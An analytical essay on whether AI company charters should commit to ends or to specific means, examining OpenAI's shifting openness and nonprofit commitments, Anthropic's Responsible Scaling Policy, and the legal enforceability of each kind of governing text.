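# Should AI organization charters commit to ends or to specific means?

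## What charters commit to and what makes a commitment bind

Organizations that build advanced artificial intelligence usually publish some account of why they exist and how they intend to behave. A charter, in the broad sense, is any founding or governing text that states such commitments. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit and stated its purpose in its filings with the state of Delaware. Anthropic, a rival that former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, has a policy on catastrophic risk that it has revised eight times since 2023. Some commitments concern outcomes, such as AI that benefits everyone, and others concern methods, such as publishing research, staying a nonprofit, or halting training when safeguards lag. AI organizations have since weakened or dropped many of their commitments to methods, sometimes because their view of the danger changed and sometimes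 because the commitments became hard to keep. People who write charters and people who criticize them still disagree about whether organizations should have promised methods at all, or only outcomes.

### Ends, means and procedures

An end is the outcome an organization says it exists to bring about. In the OpenAI Charter, a page of principles from 2018, OpenAI states its end as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". It defines AGI as AI systems that act largely on their own and outperform people at most economically valuable work.

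A means is a particular method, legal form or rule of conduct that an organization adopts to serve an end. The same page includes one, "publishing most of our AI research", which was then part of OpenAI's commitment to provide public goods. OpenAI added in the same sentence that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing later.

A procedural commitment is a promise about how an organization will make, review or disclose its decisions, whatever it decides. In the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its current policy on catastrophic risk, Anthropic promises that when it changes the policy, "we will publicly share the updated version" no later than the day the change takes effect. Anthropic could rewrite nearly everything else in the document and still keep that promise. It also promises to hire an outside reviewer about once a year to check "procedural compliance, not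 substantive outcomes". In its description of the policy's first version, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organization GovAI, similarly distinguishes Anthropic's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards from "procedural commitments" such as appointing an officer to run the policy.

The distinction between ends and means is relative. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has denied that building AGI is OpenAI's purpose, though it looks like it. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter from legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI staff, quotes him as saying, "The true mission is for AGI to go well for humanity". On that account, OpenAI could succeed by helping someone else build AGI.

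Staying a nonprofit is a harder case. OpenAI's leaders treat the legal form as a means. In October 2025 they turned the company's business arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose founding document names a public benefit that directors must balance against shareholders' interests. OpenAI afterwards described itself as a nonprofit "dedicated to that same mission". Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, had sued, arguing that staying a nonprofit was part of OpenAI's obligation. Altman and OpenAI answered that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

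Twelve former employees backed Musk in a proposed brief, which the judge declined to accept. They wrote that taking control away from the nonprofit "would fundamentally violate its mission" (quoted by NBC San Diego). That wording suggests an end, but the reasons they gave were mostly about usefulness. The Star's *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* (2025) reports their arguments that the nonprofit's oversight was crucial to OpenAI's strategy and that the structure had helped with recruitment. The point about recruitment explains a good deal of the disagreement. Someone who gave money or took a job because of the legal form has, in their own eyes, bargained for that form, and a cleverer route to the same outcome doesn't give them what they bargained for.

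The founding document doesn't settle the matter either. OpenAI attached its December 2015 certificate of incorporation to its charity registration, *Initial Registration Form* (2017). A single article of the certificate covers the nonprofit form, a bar on private gain and an aim of open-sourcing technology. The "specific purpose" in that article is to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology, which most people would call a method, and the next sentence mentions the benefit to the public.

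One way to tell whether someone regards a commitment as a means is to ask whether they would drop it if it turned out to damage the outcome it was meant to serve.

### Who can enforce which text

How much a promise binds depends on where the organization wrote it down, because different people can go to court to enforce different kinds of text. Six kinds matter here, ordered roughly from weakest to strongest legal force.

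A blog post has the least binding force. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay on his personal website, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Reporters, customers and staff can embarrass Anthropic if it quietly resumes, but they can't make it keep the pause. There is one legal limit on such posts. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) bars developers of the largest models from making materially false or misleading statements anywhere about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statements were reasonable and in good faith. The ban therefore covers lies, but probably not a sincere promise that the company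 later abandons.

A charter or principles page is written more deliberately than a blog post but is hardly more enforceable. In its Charter, for example, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI first. If OpenAI kept competing, the rival would probably have no legal claim based on the web page alone. Staff can and do appeal to such a page in arguments with their managers, but it binds the organization further only if another document with legal force refers to it.

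Internal policies contain most of the detail. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) "voluntary" and enforces it mainly through its own people, namely the officer responsible for the policy, the board, and employees, who can report violations anonymously. The amendment rule is also internal. The chief executive and the responsible officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company.

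California has since given policies of this type some legal force. A company that trains the largest models and has annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. If it breaks its own framework, only the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for a company like OpenAI, whose value OPB gave as $852 billion in May 2026. The company writes its own framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Breaking a promise in the RSP does not necessarily violate the statute, because Anthropic addresses the statute's requirements in separate compliance documents.

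Contracts bind the people who sign them, and those people can sue. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, that capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the first round. All investors and employees signed agreements that the company's obligation to the Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". These agreements gave the Charter, a web page, some contractual force. An investor who had signed could hardly complain if OpenAI put the Charter ahead of profit, but it is much less clear that anyone gained the right to complain if OpenAI put profit ahead of the Charter. The signatories can also agree to new terms without the public's involvement.

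Donors are in a similar position to contracting parties if they attach conditions to their gifts, but otherwise their position is weak. At the trial of Musk's suit in 2026, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy argued that his money had come without conditions, so he did "not have a charitable trust to enforce" (Michigan Public, 2026). A charitable trust is property held for a stated charitable purpose. Even a valid claim can fail if it is brought too late. The jury never reached Eddy's argument because it found that Musk had sued after the three-year limit had run out, and the judge dismissed the claims as untimely (Fortune, 2026).

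A certificate of incorporation is the legal document, filed with a state, that creates a corporation. Who can enforce it depends on the kind of corporation. For a nonprofit, the state attorney general can act on the public's behalf. Not for Private Gain argued that any act threatening OpenAI's charitable purpose would be *ultra vires*, or beyond the corporation's legal powers. It also pointed out that in a public benefit corporation (PBC), only shareholders can sue over the balance between profit and public benefit, and they have the strongest financial reasons to favor profit. Anthropic is a PBC whose stated benefit, quoted in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Its directors may pursue that aim alongside investors' returns, and may sometimes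 put it first, but they have no duty to do so that an outsider could enforce. A later letter from Not for Private Gain noted that a certificate can impose a stricter duty than this default if its drafters write one in.

Legal force does little for a commitment if its wording is vague. In its 2015 certificate, OpenAI undertook to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". "When applicable" works as an escape clause, wording that releases an organization from a commitment under stated conditions, but the certificate does not state the conditions, so a breach would have been very difficult to prove. Amodei's pause is far more definite, but no one can enforce it.

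An agreement with a regulator is the most binding of the six. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object, and both secured terms. Delaware's Attorney General, Kathy Jennings, announced hers in Delaware News (2025), and California's are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). On safety and security questions, the new company's board must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a model's release. The nonprofit must give the Attorney General 21 days' written notice before consenting to any change in the company's mission. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing.

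The agreement still has gaps. Only one elected official can enforce it, and that official may choose not to. A right to 21 days' notice does not include a right to veto. OpenAI also agreed that the new company "will publish" the OpenAI Charter, which the agreement describes as the principles the company will use to carry out its mission. Failing to publish the Charter would clearly breach the agreement, but it is less clear whether failing to follow it would.

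### The same method under two threat models

Whether a method makes sense depends on the threat model, which is an account of who or what could cause harm, and how. If the danger is that one company will monopolize AI, publishing research is a sensible defense because it lets everyone else keep up. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, raised a similar concern in 2015 when he wrote that if AI was coming anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". But if the danger is an attacker who wants to copy a dangerous system, publishing the same research saves the attacker months of work. The end, AI that benefits everyone, is the same in both cases. Even California's transparency law allows for the second danger by letting companies black out parts of their published safety documents to protect public safety or cybersecurity.

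When an organization's threat model changes but its promise doesn't, it is left with an outdated means, a promised method that no longer serves the end for which it was adopted. But a company may have other reasons to say its threat model has changed. For example, secrecy keeps research from competitors as well as attackers. To outsiders, an honest correction can therefore look just like mission drift, the gradual movement away from a stated end without an open decision to abandon it.

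### Two positions

People on both sides have used the story of Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them. Not for Private Gain approvingly describes OpenAI as having tried to bind itself this way in 2019. Semafor reported that when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, one of its board members used the same image to describe what the company should avoid.

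The board member's side holds that a charter should fix the end firmly and leave methods to documents the organization can revise as it learns, because surprises undermine methods but not ends. OpenAI's founders did not foresee how much computing power the work would need, and by 2019 its leaders had concluded that donations could not pay for it. Anthropic writes in its policy that it cannot yet specify in any detail which tests will show that a model is dangerous, or which safeguards will then be enough. It adds that if one company keeps a promise to pause while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections may set the pace, which is worse for the end the pause was supposed to serve. On this view, fixing a method in advance relies on the charter's writers having understood a problem that they probably didn't understand early on.

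The opposing view is that only commitments to methods constrain an organization, because ends are too vague to check. An outsider can find out whether a laboratory published its research or paused its training, but not whether a particular product launch "benefits all of humanity". *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who moved to Anthropic, told the court that the OpenAI Charter had served as a "smoke screen" that attracted idealistic staff while providing "no real check" on the company's growth. Anthropic has drawn a similar complaint from ABC News, whose headline on *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) described the company's filing for a stock market listing as giving it "wiggle room". Ends can also change. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) compared versions of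 Anthropic's certificate and found that in 2021 the company's stated benefit was the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", which later versions replaced with humanity's "long term benefit". Both wordings are so vague that it is hard to think of a decision one would permit and the other forbid.

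## OpenAI's commitment to openness, 2015 to 2026

OpenAI's best-known commitment to a method, openness, is in its name. An AI company can be open in some ways but not others. It can publish papers on how its systems work, release its code, share its patents, or release a model's weights (the numbers the model learned in training) so that anyone can run a copy. In its early texts, OpenAI was vague about which of these it meant, and it promised less than its name suggests.

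### What OpenAI wrote and what its founders told each other

In its launch announcement of December 11, 2015, OpenAI (2015) wrote that its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work, whether as papers, blog posts, or code", which did not guarantee publication. It made a firmer promise to share its patents, "if any", with the world. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, filed three days earlier, contains the open-source clause with its undefined "when applicable". When it registered as a charity in California in 2017, OpenAI described itself as an organization that "wants to openly share its plans and capabilities along the way".

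None of these texts commits OpenAI to publishing everything, but readers could easily get that impression. In March 2016 a fact-checker for Wired asked whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research. Greg Brockman drafted an answer and checked it with Elon Musk. He wrote that giving research away was the best approach in the short term, but that later "it might be better not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". Musk replied, "Sounds good". Their exchange is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of emails that became public through Musk's lawsuit.

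The founders had planned for exceptions even before the launch. In June 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that they would have "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". That November he proposed that the bylaws require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and that the researchers' employment contracts refer to this rule. This would have been a procedural commitment with a named decision-maker. The bylaws that OpenAI filed in 2017 may not include the rule, since their table of contents has no heading about releasing technology.

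Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, wrote the most quoted email on January 2, 2016. Demis Hassabis, who ran the rival laboratory DeepMind, had written to Musk that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" and might make the world more dangerous, and had linked to "Should AI Be Open?", an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex. (The sender's name is redacted in the court exhibit, but Hassabis's first name appears at the bottom of the copy on Internal Tech Emails.) Musk forwarded the message, and Sutskever answered within the hour.

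Sutskever began with the essay's main worry, a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system goes from modest abilities to overwhelming ones very quickly. If that happened and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind. So as OpenAI got closer to building AI, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, "but it's totally OK to not share the science". He added in parentheses that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup" five minutes later.

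Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, charging that it had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI (2024) replied that he had always understood that its mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI", and offered Sutskever's email as proof. In the body of the reply, OpenAI ended its quotation from the email just before the parenthesis about recruitment.

The missing words give another reason for openness, unrelated to safety or to spreading the benefits of AI. Other emails also mention recruitment. Three days before the launch, Musk told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". Brockman wanted the announcement to appeal to researchers, "or at least the subset we want to hire". This motive is not unusual. The philosopher Nick Bostrom observed in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that researchers prefer employers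 who let them publish, because publishing builds their reputations, so a laboratory competing for talent has a selfish reason to be open. But a method adopted partly for recruitment becomes less useful to an organization once it can attract people in other ways.

The emails record very little disagreement among the founders. The objection came from a competitor, and everyone who answered it accepted that OpenAI would become less open at some point. A researcher would not have gathered this from the launch announcement.

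OpenAI narrowed the gap between its private and public positions in its 2018 Charter, which turned Sutskever's private view of 2016 into public policy but left out his point about recruitment. OpenAI wrote there that it was publishing "most" of its research and expected to publish less later, but that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. The Charter omits the earlier references to code and patents.

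### From GPT-2 to GPT-6

OpenAI first relied on that sentence in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), a team that included Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, said it would publish a technical paper and a small version of the model but withhold the full version, the training code and the dataset. It feared people would use the model to produce fake news, spam and phishing messages cheaply. The team quoted the Charter's forecast, described GPT-2 as perhaps the "early beginnings of such concerns", and admitted it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

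OpenAI then released larger versions over nine months. It measured them in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. (It first gave the two smaller sizes as 117 and 345 million and later corrected them.)

| Release | Parameters | What OpenAI reported at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million | Larger versions could produce deceptive or abusive text at scale |
| May 2019 | 355 million | Many groups could already train a similar model |
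| August 2019 | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | "No strong evidence of misuse so far" |

The evidence behind these steps was mixed. In its August post releasing a larger version of GPT-2, OpenAI reported a study by partners at Cornell University in which 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. OpenAI wrote that results like this made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models". By November the Cornell team had scored the credibility of each version's text out of 10, giving the full model 6.91, the August version 6.72 and the May version 6.07. OpenAI cited the small increase from the August version to the full model as a reason to release the full model, though the larger increase had come with the August version. Another partner had shown that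 extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI also conceded that it couldn't know of every threat and that determined people could build such models themselves, as two master's students at Brown University already had.

Critics at the time objected more to how OpenAI handled the release than to its caution. The digital rights group EFF took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but argued that its release strategy "could have been much better" and that hinting at dangers without backing them up carries its own risks. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, described OpenAI's approach more favorably, as a way to buy time for testing and for society to adjust.

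Seven years later, in *Our principles*, a statement of how OpenAI now means to pursue its mission, Altman (2026) wrote that the concern over GPT-2 was "obviously in retrospect" a "misplaced worry". He is probably right about GPT-2, although OpenAI's 2019 evidence was only that nobody had noticed much misuse in nine months. If so, OpenAI first invoked the Charter's safety exception over a danger that didn't exist. Altman credits the episode with leading OpenAI to "iterative deployment", which means putting steadily more capable systems into use and learning from what happens. He doesn't conclude that OpenAI should have been more open, and a company can deploy iteratively without publishing anything about how its systems work.

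GPT-3 followed in 2020, and this time OpenAI didn't release the weights at all. Customers could use the model only through an API, an interface for sending text to a model on OpenAI's computers and getting text back. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for preferring an API to open-sourcing: selling access would help pay for its research, the models were so big that few people outside large companies could run them anyway, and OpenAI could cut off anyone who misused an API but could never take back released weights. OpenAI still published a paper about GPT-3, so withholding the weights was arguably consistent with the Charter, whose clause is about publishing research and doesn't mention weights.

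GPT-4 is harder to reconcile with the clause. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI disclosed that the model was a Transformer, the standard design for language models, trained on public and licensed data and then adjusted with human feedback. It withheld the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computation, how it built the dataset, and the training method. It cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Of these two reasons, OpenAI had given only safety in the Charter. It also said it planned to share further details with outside parties who could advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

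Competition later pushed OpenAI toward openness. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had narrowed OpenAI's lead with models that anyone could download, Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open-sourcing its technology. Naveen Rao, a vice president at the data company Databricks, told Fortune (2025) that an open-weight model would give OpenAI a presence among customers who didn't want to use ChatGPT or the API. Fortune's report quoted no one saying that OpenAI had changed its mind about safety. OpenAI released its open-weight models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025 (Hugging Face, *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!*, 2025). It had already released other open weights since GPT-2, for Whisper and CLIP, two smaller models for speech and images.

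In late 2026 OpenAI's leading models are closed. As of November 10, every entry in OpenAI's list of releases since GPT-5.6 in July was a product or model available through its own services, and OpenAI described none of them as open-weight. In one entry, OpenAI offers 100,000 academic researchers free use of its most advanced models, but no way to inspect the models' internals. The US government also now has some say over what OpenAI releases. GPT-5.6 was the first leading American model to go public after a government review, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026).

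The danger of releasing a model's weights is also far more concrete than it was in 2019, when OpenAI was deciding whether to release GPT-2. In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, OpenAI concluded that its new model GPT-6 Astra could, with the right tools, find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

The other half of the Charter's forecast, about sharing more safety research, has held up better. OpenAI now runs a blog for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. In the first post, *Hello World*, OpenAI's researchers compare the blog to a lab notebook and promise to share work "that otherwise wouldn't have been published".

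### Whether openness makes AI safer

Bostrom's paper is still a good place to start because he distinguishes between kinds of openness. Publishing source code and scientific results can have very different effects from publishing safety techniques or an organization's goals.

His main worry about openness on code and science was that it could make the race to develop AI closer. A developer a year ahead of its rivals can spend some of that year on testing, or accept a safety measure that makes its system slower or less capable, and still finish first. If it publishes its methods as it goes, its rivals stay close behind, and any precaution that takes time may give the lead to a developer that skips it. He also thought openness might make it less likely that a small group would monopolize the benefits of AI, and he didn't claim to know which effect was larger. He was more confident about openness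 on safety measures and goals, because it lets outsiders help with a project's safety work and monitor its plans. OpenAI made roughly the same distinction in its Charter a year later.

The race argument works only if secrecy preserves a lead, which is open to some doubt. DeepSeek closed much of the gap even though OpenAI had disclosed little about GPT-4. But it might have caught up sooner if OpenAI had published everything.

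In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) looked at a different danger, deliberate misuse, and asked whether a publication helps attackers more than it helps defenders. How much it helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it, so publication matters most for people skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. How much it helps defenders depends on whether a fix exists and how hard it is to get the fix to everyone who needs it.

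Much of the case for releasing GPT-2 in full came from computer security, where researchers routinely publish the flaws they find after warning the software's maker. Shevlane and Dafoe explained that this works because programmers can often patch a flaw within weeks, the patch removes the problem completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. Many misuses of AI have no such patch. In their example, criminals used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognizing each other by voice, which is useful and very hard to change. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases.

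Shevlane and Dafoe also rejected an argument that OpenAI relied on. OpenAI released the 355-million-parameter GPT-2 partly because other groups could soon build the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe thought researchers should set that aside and ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt. Otherwise every laboratory can justify a release by pointing to another laboratory. Their rule is demanding for a single company, which bears the disadvantages of holding back whether or not anybody joins it.

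Astra complicates their comparison because it finds software flaws itself. Programmers can still patch each flaw, but publishing the weights would let attackers find new ones, possibly faster than anyone could fix them. I think this is the strongest case yet for closed weights. It is a weaker case for withholding scientific papers, since an attacker would still need the money and computing power to train a comparable model.

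The standard reply is that secrecy protects profits and concentrates power, whatever it does for safety. Viktoriya Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, wrote that many people were "justifiably afraid" of a few hands having the power to create AGI and decide its values. OpenAI's own explanations give this reply some support, since it cited revenue as a reason for secrecy about GPT-3 and competition as a reason for secrecy about GPT-4. Secrecy also makes it harder to check whether it is warranted. Shevlane and Dafoe acknowledged this drawback, noting that openness gives outsiders some of the view they need of laboratories' work to hold laboratories accountable, but they deliberately left such benefits out of their calculation.

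On paper, Altman shares the fear of concentrated power. In his 2026 principles, he warned against a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence, and he proposed to prevent it by giving as many people as possible access to AI. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* (2026) pointed out that this reasoning lets OpenAI remain a central provider while presenting itself as a force for decentralization.

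Much of the disagreement is about a company's power to cut off users of its API. In a submission to the US government, OpenAI (2024) said that it and Microsoft had found state-backed hackers using its models and had disrupted their work. If the hackers had obtained the weights, they could have run the models on their own machines, undetected. But a company could also use this power against competitors or critics. Releasing the weights removes the power in both cases, so nobody can settle in advance, for every model, whether to release them. The answer depends on how much damage the model could do and how much people trust the company.

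### The publication clause as a piece of drafting

The Charter's clause has some virtues. In it, OpenAI told readers in 2018 that it expected to publish less and explained why, so anyone who joined later had fair warning. The founders had already expected this when they wrote the launch announcement, but they didn't say so there.

OpenAI's forecast that it would publish less didn't commit it to any level of publishing. Publishing less would fulfill the forecast, and nobody would have complained if it had kept publishing as before. The statement that it publishes "most" of its research is also hard to check, because "most" depends on how the research is counted. A laboratory could publish ninety minor papers, withhold the ten important ones, and still truthfully claim to publish most of its research.

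The clause does limit the acceptable reasons for publishing less to safety and security, so a reader can say that OpenAI went beyond its Charter when it cited competition in the GPT-4 report. Even this limit is weak, because OpenAI also had a safety reason, and outsiders couldn't tell how much each reason influenced the decision.

OpenAI set no test for when to publish less. It didn't say how dangerous a result must be to be withheld, who would decide, or which danger it meant. Sutskever's hard takeoff and Bostrom's race are reasons to withhold scientific ideas, while the fear of spam and phishing was a reason to withhold a finished model but still publish the paper. The phrase "safety and security concerns" covers all of these, so it could justify withholding almost anything.

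In OpenAI's defense, nobody in 2018 could have written a good threshold for withholding a model. If the Charter had barred the release of any model that writes convincing news articles, GPT-2 would have stayed withheld for no good reason. But the Charter could have set a procedure instead, like the decent one OpenAI improvised for GPT-2. OpenAI gave its reasons, promised to discuss the decision again in six months, listed the factors it was weighing, brought in outside researchers and reported what they found. Because none of this was in the Charter, OpenAI had no obligation to repeat it for GPT-4, and the GPT-4 report contains one sentence of reasons and no date for reconsidering them. The Stanford report suggested going further and having a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access to a model, so that auditors needn't fear losing access if they published something unflattering.

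OpenAI has since written a partial test for release in its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy that grades models by their catastrophic risk. As OpenAI described it in 2024, it would not release a model graded "High" or "Critical", openly or otherwise, unless safeguards brought the risk down to "Medium". Before releasing open weights, it would also have to consider how a malicious user might modify the model. The framework addresses when a model is too dangerous to release, but it gives OpenAI no reason to publish a harmless result that a competitor would like to see.

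In his 2026 principles, Altman promises to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but nothing about publishing research. The Charter, still linked at the foot of OpenAI's website, still describes publishing "most of our AI research" as something OpenAI does "Today".

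## OpenAI's nonprofit form and its mission statement

A nonprofit still controls OpenAI, but it controls much less than it did in 2015. The founders chose the nonprofit form mainly to keep investors out. In the launch announcement, they argued that research "free from financial obligations" could focus on doing good. In May 2015, Altman had written to Musk about a structure in which "the tech belongs to the world via some sort of nonprofit", while the staff would still earn what a successful startup pays. In November, a few weeks before the launch, Musk wrote that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably work better.

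### The capped-profit company

The founders announced pledges of $1 billion, but OpenAI later said it had received roughly $130 million in donations. In 2017 the founders discussed a for-profit version of OpenAI and fell out over who would run it. Altman and Brockman later testified that Musk had demanded control and stopped paying when they refused, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Musk testified that he left because his co-founders had decided to start a for-profit and wouldn't give him a fair share of it.

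In March 2019 the remaining leaders set up OpenAI LP. It capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment, so an investor who put in $10 million could get back at most $1 billion. Anything above that went to the nonprofit, which also ran the business. OpenAI reserved governance of AGI for the nonprofit and excluded AGI from Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology.

The cap on investors' returns mattered only if OpenAI built something so valuable that they made more than a hundred times their investment, in which case a charity would collect the excess. It would have had no effect if OpenAI had become a moderately successful software company. The cap was a well-chosen means because the mission is about OpenAI building something that valuable. Such returns looked unlikely in 2019. They look less unlikely at OpenAI's 2026 valuation of $852 billion, but OpenAI had abolished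 the cap by then.

### The failed removal of Altman

The nonprofit's board publicly used its full power once, on November 17, 2023, when it dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Within days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned in less than a week, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board.

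Employees and Microsoft had a say in who ran OpenAI, although no governing text gave them one, because the nonprofit would have controlled very little if the company's staff had left. Many employees also held stakes in the business that would have lost most of their value if it had collapsed. In the 2019 agreements, employees accepted that the Charter came before their financial interests, but the agreements left them free to resign.

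People on both sides tend to overestimate how much the episode reveals about the mission. The directors accused Altman of a lack of candor but never publicly said that he had endangered the mission. Nobody can tell whether the staff would have backed him in a dispute openly about safety.

### The plan to drop nonprofit control, and its reversal

In late 2024 investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI on the condition that the money would become debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company with no profit caps on its shares (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*). That December OpenAI proposed a public benefit corporation (PBC) that would "run and control" the business. The nonprofit would keep a minority stake and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science.

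Delaware's Attorney General, Kathy Jennings, had already opened a review in October. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets, and Not for Private Gain published its open letter the same month. On May 5 OpenAI dropped the part of the plan that would have removed the nonprofit from control. It did so after "engagement and prompting" from the two officials, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

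Ten days later, OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) told Bonta that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus, and defended the change of form as a way to serve the mission. OpenAI also went ahead and abolished the profit caps.

The conversion took effect on October 28, 2025. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compared the new structure with the earlier one and the abandoned plan, and the table below draws on that comparison.

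| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Manages the business | None beyond a minority shareholder's | Appoints directors and must approve safety and security decisions |
| Mission ahead of profit | On every question | Not required | On safety and security only |
| Cap on investors' returns | Yes | Not mentioned | No |
| Nonprofit's financial share | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly $30 billion, or 9 to 19% | 26%, about $130 billion, plus a warrant |
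| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | Not mentioned | No special right |

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, became far richer on paper, with shares worth close to $200 billion by September 2026. Whether it got a fair price depends on how large OpenAI becomes. Its 26% stake is worth more than its old rights if OpenAI merely does very well, but possibly much less if AGI produces enormous profits, because profits above the caps would have gone to the nonprofit. The warrant makes up some of the difference by giving the Foundation additional shares, in a number OpenAI hasn't disclosed, if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain objected that this rewards the Foundation for speed, when its safety committee is supposed to be willing to slow the company down.

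Microsoft, which ended up with a stake of about 27% in OpenAI, gained more secure rights. Fortune (2025) reported that it keeps access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until someone verifies that AGI exists, whichever comes first. Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, but OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. Microsoft's license had previously excluded AGI, which left OpenAI free to build AGI and decide not to sell it. Not For Private Gain considered the removal of this exclusion a serious loss, and wrote that OpenAI had promoted its commercial goals "from means to end".

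### What the attorneys general required

Under Delaware law, the Attorney General represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit, and the Delaware Department of Justice noted that for OpenAI these are "all of humanity". That gave Jennings and Bonta their bargaining power. In a statement from the California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said the concessions he had secured would ensure charitable assets are used for their intended purpose and put safety first.

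Under the most important terms, the Foundation holds a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to rewrite its mission, sell itself, or create other shares that can vote on directors. But these rights last only as long as the Foundation holds the Class N stock, and in the memorandum the California Attorney General let the Foundation's own board decide whether to give it up. Other shareholders can also dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

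The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has what the memorandum calls "an effective approval right" on safety, so it can halt a release even when the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but may attend all its meetings. A September 2024 board resolution sets the precise limits of the committee's authority, but OpenAI hasn't published it, so outsiders don't know which decisions count as "safety and security".

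Nearly the same people sit on both boards, and several terms address this overlap. Within a year, the Foundation had to have a second director who, like Kolter, served only on its board. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on which duties they owe to whom. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies.

OpenAI also accepted more supervision. The company must report publicly every year on its progress toward the mission. Its senior staff must be available to meet with Bonta's office quarterly, and members of the Foundation's board must be available twice a year. If OpenAI proposes a change that requires advance notice, the Attorney General can hire experts to study it at the Foundation's expense.

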